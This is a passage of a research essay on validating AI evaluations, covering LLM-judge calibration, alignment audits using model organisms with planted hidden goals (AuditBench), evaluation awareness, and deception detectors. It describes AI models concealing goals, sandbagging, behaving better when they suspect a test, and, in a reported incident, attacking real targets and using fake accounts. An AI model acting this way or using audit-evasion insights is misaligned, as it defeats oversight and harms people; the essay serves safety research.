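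Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can lower its accuracy. If GPT-4o recognises a long success 36% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of three verdicts recognises it only 30% of the time. Ameur and colleagues point out that majority voting moves accuracy further from one half, so it helps only when a single verdict is right more than half the time.

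They then simulated a leaderboard of four agents that produce different kinds of trajectory. To test the usual correction under the most favorable conditions, they supplied the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration set. One agent's score was still off by 24.5 points on average, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and the correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any of 250 runs.

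One response is to measure the judge separately on each kind of trajectory. Ameur and colleagues tried this in another simulation with 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the kinds with enough labels to be useful made up only 21% of a new agent's attempts. With 4,800 labels they made up 80%, but the estimated success rate was still wrong by 8 points on average. If an agent behaves in ways no earlier agent did, there may be no relevant labels, and the success rate can then only be given as a range. In one example, calibration covered 80% of the attempts, so the success rate could lie anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, and applying the error rates from short attempts to the long ones gave 43.1%, which is outside the range.

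### Auditing a random sample

Ameur and colleagues recommend fixing this by having people label a random sample of each agent's attempts, chosen with known probabilities. A statistical model first predicts the human label for every attempt from the judge's verdict and features such as length. For each attempt that people label, the evaluator subtracts the prediction from the real label and divides the result by the attempt's probability of being sampled. To estimate the success rate, the evaluator sums these results, divides by the total number of attempts, and adds the average prediction.

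If each attempt has a 12% chance of being in the sample, each labelled one stands in for about eight. If the predictions are 20 points too high, the labelled attempts will show this on average and the correction will remove it. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided that the prediction for each attempt does not use that attempt's own label. When every attempt has the same chance of selection, the method is essentially the one that Chen, Lu and colleagues recommend.

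In the simulation with 48 kinds of trajectory, labelling a random 12% of attempts reduced the average error to about 2 points. In the four-agent simulation, the bias was below 0.3 points and the method usually put the agents in the correct order. Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real agents with live judges, but selecting attempts at random prevents bias without any assumption about the judge.

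The selection has to be random. If reviewers pick whichever attempts look suspicious, nobody knows how many other attempts each one represents. An evaluator may sample uncertain cases more often, which makes the estimate more precise, but must record every case's probability of selection and keep it above zero.

Watching an audit's results as they come in can also mislead people, because they may stop when the result looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt. The interval contained the true rate throughout in only 53.5% of the audits. A wider interval, designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee holds only while the agent stays the same, so the audit has to start again after an update.

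### Whose labels count as the truth?

Random audits and PPI++ estimate what the labellers would have said about every case. They do not establish that the labellers are right, and a different panel of labellers can completely change the verdict on a judge.

For the SummEval dataset, three experts and five online crowdworkers separately rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries. Its ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The same judge would therefore look fairly good if checked against the experts and worthless if checked against the crowdworkers.

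Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings, like the judge's, had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers', and replacing the judge with models from the same family, from a sixty-fourth of its size upwards, made no difference to the agreement with the crowd. This suggests that the judge wasn't too weak to follow the crowdworkers. Both panels passed the standard test for labels, which is whether the raters are consistent with one another, but that did not show that either panel was measuring the right thing.

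Narayanan found that the crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article was being summarised, but varied no more between the 16 summarising systems than chance would predict. The experts' ratings differed clearly between systems. The crowdworkers' labels are therefore useless for comparing summarising systems. This is a reason to prefer the experts' labels for that purpose, but it doesn't prove them right. The experts had also seen one another's first ratings before giving their final ones, which may have made them agree more.

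Expert labels can also be unreliable when the property is hard to define. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, while an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the conversations by reading them. When the judge graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

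To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of them, the agent changed the database when the airline's or shop's policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The table shows how several judges handled these 11, and how many of the 55 faultless conversations they wrongly failed. Each judge could read the full conversation.

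| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Faultless conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule fails a conversation if the agent changed the database when the benchmark expected no change, or made no change when the benchmark expected one. It was almost certain to catch the 11 cases, because Im defined them as unexpected changes that the labellers also considered wrong. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the labellers found fault with the decision to change the database, mostly because the agent made an expected change in the wrong way. Adding the policy to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt turned it from a judge that passed about half of the forbidden changes into one that failed most of the faultless conversations.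 A judge's error rates therefore depend on its prompt, and a developer who edits the prompt has to measure them again.

Im and the colleague often disagreed about whether the agent had complied with the policy, giving the same answer for 65% of conversations. They met and settled on a narrower criterion, under which an agent complied if the final outcome did, even if it had made and corrected mistakes on the way. Labelling the conversations again with this criterion raised agreement to 74%. They discussed the remaining disagreements until every conversation had a label. Against those final labels, none of the four automatic evaluators that Im ran on the full set did better than calling every agent compliant.

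A stricter criterion would have produced different labels and therefore different error rates for every judge. Someone has to choose the criterion before calibration, and labelling can't show that the choice was right. An outside labeller would also have been more independent than the author and a colleague.

### What a few new labels can show

Calibration can work even when a judge is inaccurate. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) shows that a judge that is right in 30% of comparisons is as informative as one that is right in 70%, because the user can reverse its verdicts. On four benchmarks, keeping weak judges in a panel usually gave better probability estimates than keeping only the best few. But Li calibrated the panels on a random half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, so the judges' biases should have been the same in both halves. Those biases may change when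 the judges evaluate a new model.

Training model B to score well with a particular judge can make such a change more likely. The training rewards any wrong answers that the judge passes, so B may learn to produce more of them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes this from failures that can appear without such training, for example when a judge calibrated on one subject grades another.

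Labelling a few of the new model's answers can reveal a large change in the judge's specificity. Suppose the developer with models A and B had labelled 50 random answers from B, of which about 20 would be wrong. With a specificity of 0.8, the judge should pass about four of those wrong answers, but with B's specificity of 0.5 it would pass about ten. If the specificity were still 0.8, the judge would pass ten or more less than 1% of the time, so the developer would probably notice the change.

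A smaller change could easily go unnoticed. If the specificity had fallen to 0.7, the judge would pass about six of the 20 wrong answers. At the old specificity, it would pass six or more by chance about one time in five, so the developer would have no good reason to object. The corrected score would be almost 6 points too high, enough to reverse the order of two similar models. As in an equivalence trial, how much a finding of no difference counts as evidence depends on how likely the check was to detect one.

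Fiedler suggests that developers can share calibration once they have established that a judge's error rates are stable across a particular set of models. A long record of stability would make it more plausible that the error rates will hold for a new model outside that set, but only labelled answers from the new model can test this. A developer who validates the judge entirely separately from measuring the new model therefore has to assume that they hold. If the developer does collect those labels, PPI++ can use them to estimate the model's accuracy directly, so checking the judge becomes part of measuring the model.

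## How can one tell that an audit that found nothing would have found something?

An alignment audit searches an AI model for behaviour or aims its developers did not intend, such as a hidden goal. Auditors question the model, place it in situations that might bring out such behaviour, and sometimes examine its internal workings. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing before release as one of the things the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on. An audit that finds nothing, like a drug trial that finds no difference between two drugs, leaves it unclear whether there was nothing to find or the test was unable to detect it.

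Drug researchers can settle that doubt by adding a placebo group. Auditors' closest equivalent is a positive control called a *model organism*, a model that researchers have trained to have a particular unwanted behaviour. If auditors can't find a behaviour that their colleagues planted, a clean result from the same methods on another model means little.

### One planted goal, four teams

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such a control as a game. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, one team trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. The objective was to exploit known biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. These biases lead reward models to score some features of an answer too highly. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then audited the model. Their methods included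 testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That is a good reason to ask what auditors had access to before relying on an audit that found nothing, though one failure doesn't prove that auditors without the data can never succeed.

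The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a later game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only question the models and read their answers were unable to identify the sandbagging ones.

These games took a lot of work for a few planted behaviours. Human auditors also can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so nobody can use the same auditors to compare a dozen methods on one model.

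### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a larger set of controls, and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some withhold information from users who might harm animals, some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour comes in four versions because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

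The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals something. The researchers had another model rewrite these confessions so that they no longer revealed the behaviour, then trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models, they used a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions. The models then confessed far less often, but all of them still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama does.

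The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
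|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for a technique and gives the auditor all the results. Without it, the auditor made poor use of the same techniques. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion on its own, the auditor never tried it.

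Honesty steering, which adjusts a model's internal state to make it more honest, made the audits worse. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the auditor wasted effort on false leads. Other tools that examine the models' internal workings helped with some of the easier models but did not match the best techniques in the table.

How the researchers had trained a model affected audit success about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training against confession, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. The highest success rate was 86.6%, for text completion with the helper on the easiest group of models.

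Some audits failed even though the auditor had seen the right evidence. One model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery and guessed wrong. An audit can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion when its tool brings up the right evidence.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The table compares how 1,000 such models would fare under an audit that catches 80% of hidden goals and one that catches 20%.

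| | Catches 80% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, and the audit finds it | 80 | 20 |
| Hidden goal, but the audit is clean | 20 | 80 |
| No hidden goal, and the audit is clean | 900 | 900 |
| Probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit | 20/920 = 2.2% | 80/980 = 8.2% |

With the first audit, a clean result removes most of the developer's worry. With the second it removes very little. Writing π for the prior probability and *s* for the audit's sensitivity, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is

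π(1 − *s*) / (1 − π*s*)

This is Senn's calculation for drug trials that report no difference, with the audit's sensitivity replacing the trial's chance of being competent. If a model has a 10% probability of having a hidden goal, an audit that finds nothing must be able to catch 53% of hidden goals to halve that probability, and 91% to lower it to 1%.

False alarms make little difference here. If the audit flagged one in ten models that had no hidden goal, the two results would be 2.4% and 9.0%. The value of a clean audit therefore depends almost entirely on the audit's sensitivity, but a clean result provides very little evidence about that sensitivity. If the developer initially thinks the audit is equally likely to have 80% or 20% sensitivity, a clean result lowers the probability of 80% sensitivity from 50% to 48%.

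Both of these made-up rates are close to rates reported in AuditBench. At its highest success rate, 86.6%, a clean audit would lower the probability from 10% to 1.5%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, the probability would fall only to 8.0%. The developer has to decide which group of planted behaviours a naturally arising hidden goal would most resemble, which can't be determined from AuditBench's results.

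Even these figures overstate how well a real auditor would do. The auditor in AuditBench knew there was a behaviour to find, unlike the physicists who faced the fake gravitational-wave signal of 2010, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to report. AuditBench also has no negative controls, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An auditor required to make ten guesses would also make ten about a harmless model, so the success rates don't measure specificity.

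Repeating an audit helps only if it misses at random. If ten independent audits that each catch 20% of hidden goals all found nothing, the probability of a hidden goal would fall from 10% to 1.2%. But in AuditBench the misses depended on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the auditor found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 audits but scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16, so more audits of the same kind would probably have missed it again. Changing the method worked much better, and two of the techniques with a helper each found that scepticism in 15 of 16 audits.

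### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Tests on model organisms measure how often an audit finds behaviours that researchers planted. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the audit would find a behaviour that arose during ordinary training. These two rates could be very different, and there is some evidence about why.

Planting a behaviour can leave traces that make it easier to find. Minder and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of its internal state, so an auditor who compares the model before and after training may be able to identify the topic of that training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this as a limitation of their own models. A behaviour that developed gradually from a huge mixture of training data might not leave such an obvious trace.

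Planting a behaviour can also damage the model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of a model with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Its makers had trained it to answer only "yes" or "no". It gave no explanation when asked, so auditors had less to work with than they would have had with a normal chatbot.

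Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should check that an organism shows the planted behaviour, that it keeps the general knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from, and that neither its written reasoning nor its internal state reveals that behaviour. By their count, AuditBench reported only the first of these checks.

The researchers tested the idea on 80 published organisms with hidden decision rules. These scored 85.7% of the original model's level on conversation and 46.7% on how natural their reasoning looked. The researchers then planted the same rules using a different training method, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and both scores improved significantly. They ran nine tools for examining a model's internal workings on both versions. One of these, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate calculations into words.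 It tended to improve more at recovering the rules of organisms whose scores had risen more, and changes in the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement.

A second published set gave a similar result. Among 19 small organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

Wang and colleagues got less consistent results when they built their own organisms. They gave medical question-answering models one of three biases, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of the models. Among organisms with the racial bias, the tools detected more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge. Among organisms with a gender bias, the tools detected less of it in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. The audits were also much more successful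 for some biases than for others. When the auditor had no access to a model's internal workings, it did best on organisms that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that damage to an organism directly changes what an audit recovers. They also warn that their checks are only proxies for realism, which researchers could satisfy without making organisms more realistic. Still, a damaged organism can be harder to audit than an intact model, which undermines the assumption that planted behaviours are always easier to find than natural ones. If that assumption held, an organism's detection rate would be an upper limit on the rate for natural behaviours. Without it, the organism's rate isn't a reliable limit in either direction.

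### How far to trust the control

Model organisms are still the best control available, mainly because someone knows the right answer. They are most useful when an audit fails. No number of clean audits of ordinary models could have shown that the team without training data failed, that questioning could not expose the sandbagging models, or that honesty steering did harm.

Finding planted behaviours is weaker evidence about an audit than missing them. Suppose an audit found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours. If those were a random sample of the behaviours that might arise, the developer could be 95% confident only that the audit's sensitivity was above 81%. But researchers chose the behaviours, partly because they could be planted. Most of them appear in ordinary conversation, unlike a plan to act only when a rare opportunity comes up. It is also unclear whether a model with a planted behaviour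 truly deceives anyone or only behaves as if it did.

Sheshadri and colleagues add that their main results come from a single base model, Llama, which has quirks of its own. If an auditor reports one of those quirks, it counts as a miss, even though the report may be true. They recommend validating tools on model organisms from many kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind best represents future models. I think a cautious developer should then calculate the value of a clean audit from the group where the tools detect the least, rather than from the average across groups.

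### When the model recognises the test

A third possible explanation for a clean audit is that the model recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it to psychology experiments in which people act differently because they know someone is studying them. A model might also have a motive to behave well during tests, such as improving its chances of release or avoiding further training that would change its values.

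A model's awareness that it is being tested has already made at least one clean audit nearly uninformative. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on the model, which says that Apollo also saw the model often state that it was being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

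Newer models very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that UK AISI tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, UK AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

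A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has a figure that comes closer to measuring whether models act on it. It examined the model's internal state during automated audits and had another model judge whether awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader who wants to discount a clean audit needs to know whether the awareness made the model's choices better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and by how much.

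Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model with a hidden goal behaves well whenever it suspects a test, suspects one in 96% of runs, and reveals the goal in 80% of the others. Each run then has a 3.2% chance of revealing the goal, and one clean run lowers a 10% probability that the model has such a goal only to 9.7%. If the suspicion came and went by chance, fifty independent runs would have about an 80% chance of revealing the goal. Repetition would not help if the model was unsuspecting only in situations too ordinary to prompt it to act on the goal. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the 96% figure alone can't rule it out.

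Testing an audit on model organisms offers little protection against models that behave better when they suspect a test. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested, so an audit could find all of them and still fail on such a model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another group's organism for evaluation awareness, which could test for this weakness.

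A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results much more than bad ones. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

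Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

### Discarding the suspicious runs

One response is to count only the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. Reflection, an American AI company, did this for its Beam model, as described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An AI auditor gave each model 16 scenarios, 20 times each. Each scenario let the model weaken a control placed on it that the task did not require it to touch. Reflection discarded runs in which the model seemed aware that it was being tested and runs that never reached the point of decision.

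Excluding runs in which the model suspected a test is sensible, but it leaves fewer runs as awareness rises. If the model suspected a test in 96% of 320 runs, about 13 would remain. If none of those 13 contained a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with about 1% for 320 runs without a violation. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, because the most tempting scenarios may be the ones that look most like tests.

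The filter can also miss suspicion that the model doesn't express. Reflection acknowledges that a lack of stated awareness isn't evidence that the model is unaware. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that a Mythos model's internal state showed that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour, with no trace of this in its written reasoning.

Beam's results also show how easily an audit can find nothing for simpler reasons. In three scenarios about continuing to run without permission, Beam committed violations at a rate of about 0.3, all of them in one scenario. An audit with only the other two would have found nothing. Several other models scored zero in that same scenario, but in the transcripts Reflection reviewed, they had not noticed that an approaching shutdown would interrupt their work. Their scores therefore don't show what they would have done if they had noticed.

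Reflection now also has Beam running a real vending business in its New York office, with limits on spending and human approval for bank transfers. Real customers and suppliers give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they also give the auditors less control over whether a serious temptation arises. Reflection and its partner, Andon Labs, therefore plan to turn selected moments from the business into scenarios they can replay many times.

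## What can be validated when no confirmed example of the property exists?

Auditors can practise on goals that colleagues have planted, but developers of deception detectors often have no confirmed example of deception. A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI model is deceiving someone. Many are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer). Developers want them because a capable deceiver could behave exactly like an honest model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to measure how well a detector works.

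Measuring a detector's sensitivity and specificity requires both positive and negative controls. Smith and colleagues worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. A transcript shows only what the model wrote, but whether it counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believed and wanted, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

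### Three ways to mislabel a lie

Deception can be instinctive, as when an opossum plays dead, or based on what someone else will think, as when a poker player bluffs. Smith and colleagues describe a model that could be doing either. Its training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons or simply picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the loan summaries would look the same either way.

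Researchers can try to distinguish habit from strategy by changing the situation. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays once it is let out. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe and described the agent's posture and gaze in the style of a novel. MASK would label this a lie, but the model may have been writing fiction, as a novelist does when writing a liar's dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did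 for prompts from real applications.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It answered as Qwen, and only long interrogation or prompts resembling jailbreaks made it revert. But telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked after a MASK scenario or when the instructions were to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake.

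This undermines a common way of labelling lies, in which researchers ask a model a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie. Researchers still use data labelled this way. In the data behind *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

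People usually infer what an animal believes from what it does and what it wants. A hungry dog that walks past unattended food probably hasn't noticed it. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its wants, and in a conversation the only actions they can observe are the model's words. They have one kind of observation and two unknowns, like a clinic that knows only its rate of positive results.

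### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem and find all of them useful but incomplete.

One option is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception. But the label still depends on the model's beliefs, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems as before.

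Another approach is to take labels from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, hardly anyone would dispute the label. But this method labels a deceptive answer as honest whenever the plan isn't written out. A detector that only recognised written plans would get a perfect score, yet it might miss every deception by a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

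Developers can also train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it. But someone then has to check that the model really holds the belief, which is the original problem. Training the model not to confess makes this harder, because it removes the most direct evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) followed this advice. It first surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. AuditBench, for example, had checked only that the planted behaviours appeared strongly enough. The team that built the sandbagging models for UK AISI's auditing game had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

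Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models that reason in writing. Some of the organisms have a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, they use the feminine form of the verb. When asked whether the user is male or female, they reason that they should deny knowing, and then do so. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, they used the planted belief 60% of the time if trained from one Qwen model and 78% if trained from the other.

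The researchers compared how well detectors recognised these trained lies with how well they recognised lies that ordinary models told when instructed to. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Doubling it and subtracting one gives Youden's J.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Youden's J, trained lies |
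|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, which reads activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads them as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. This comparison favoured the judge, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so their test can include only lies that some method can detect.

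They conclude that current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal," but think detectors could still help auditors as one tool among several. All four detectors did better on instructed lies when the models were more capable, but nobody knows whether this also holds for trained lies.

A fourth workaround is to study models as they carry out tasks, because their actions may reveal their beliefs. But behavior in real situations also has more possible innocent explanations. For example, Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts in UK AISI's hacking test look like clear deception, but the model may have believed that its targets were simulated.

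The last workaround is to develop a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues say that nobody could show that this had worked, though they don't say that it will fail. A developer would need good evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's warning. The results on trained lies are discouraging, although those lies are not confirmed examples of strategic deception either.

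Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require anyone to label which statements are lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is useful. However, the detector may learn something specific to the game. In Werewolf, where some players have a secret role, it could do well by recognising who has the role.

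### How psychologists test for anxiety

Psychologists have long measured qualities that have no reference standard. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) called such a quality a *construct*, meaning an attribute that people are assumed to have and that affects their test results. Anxiety is an example. A psychiatrist's opinion can't serve as the reference standard for an anxiety test, because it may be no more accurate than the test.

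Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to check the test against everything the theory of the construct predicts. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly when given painful electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career aims. If the first two predictions hold and the third doesn't, anxiety becomes the better interpretation.

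Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws linking a construct to other constructs and to observations a *nomological network*. A good network can eventually produce a better instrument than the one it started from. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Thermometers then gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why. People now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, but unlike Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge, it involved predictions that could have failed.

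A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because "any link in the chain may be wrong." Suppose theory predicts that paranoid patients will give a certain kind of answer on the Rorschach inkblot test, and they don't. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. The choice between the first two depends on how much other evidence supports the test and the theory. If both are weakly supported, the result shows only that they are inconsistent with each other.

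The Apollo probe's failure on trained lies has the same three explanations. The probe may not detect lying at all. The theory that trained and instructed lies look alike inside a model may be wrong, or the organisms may not have been lying. The threshold used in the experiment may have been badly chosen. When Cooney and colleagues ignored the threshold, the probe scored lies higher than honest replies about 75% of the time, so its scores still carried some information. They also found an apparent error in how an earlier evaluation of this kind of probe had set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the sensitivity from at least 96% to 73%.

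Cooney and colleagues narrowed down the explanations by having ordinary models follow written instructions to behave like the gender organisms. The Did-You-Lie probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training the organisms had caused its problems. The Apollo probe was near chance even without the training, so it probably can't detect this kind of lie.

### Comparing several traits by several methods

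Agreement between two tests can be misleading if they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. They illustrate this with a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's personalities by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The table shows two of its traits, with each measure's consistency in brackets.

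| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of honesty correlate at only 0.12. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlate slightly more, at 0.14, with *courtesy* on the word test. Their ratings of honesty and courtesy correlate at 0.74, almost as high as the consistency of either rating. The classmates may have been recording a general impression of each child. Someone who saw only their ratings might have taken the high consistency as a sign that the ratings measured honesty well.

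Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a table:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods clearly agree.
- They agree more than measures of different traits by different methods.
- They also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The traits are related to one another in a similar pattern whichever method is used.

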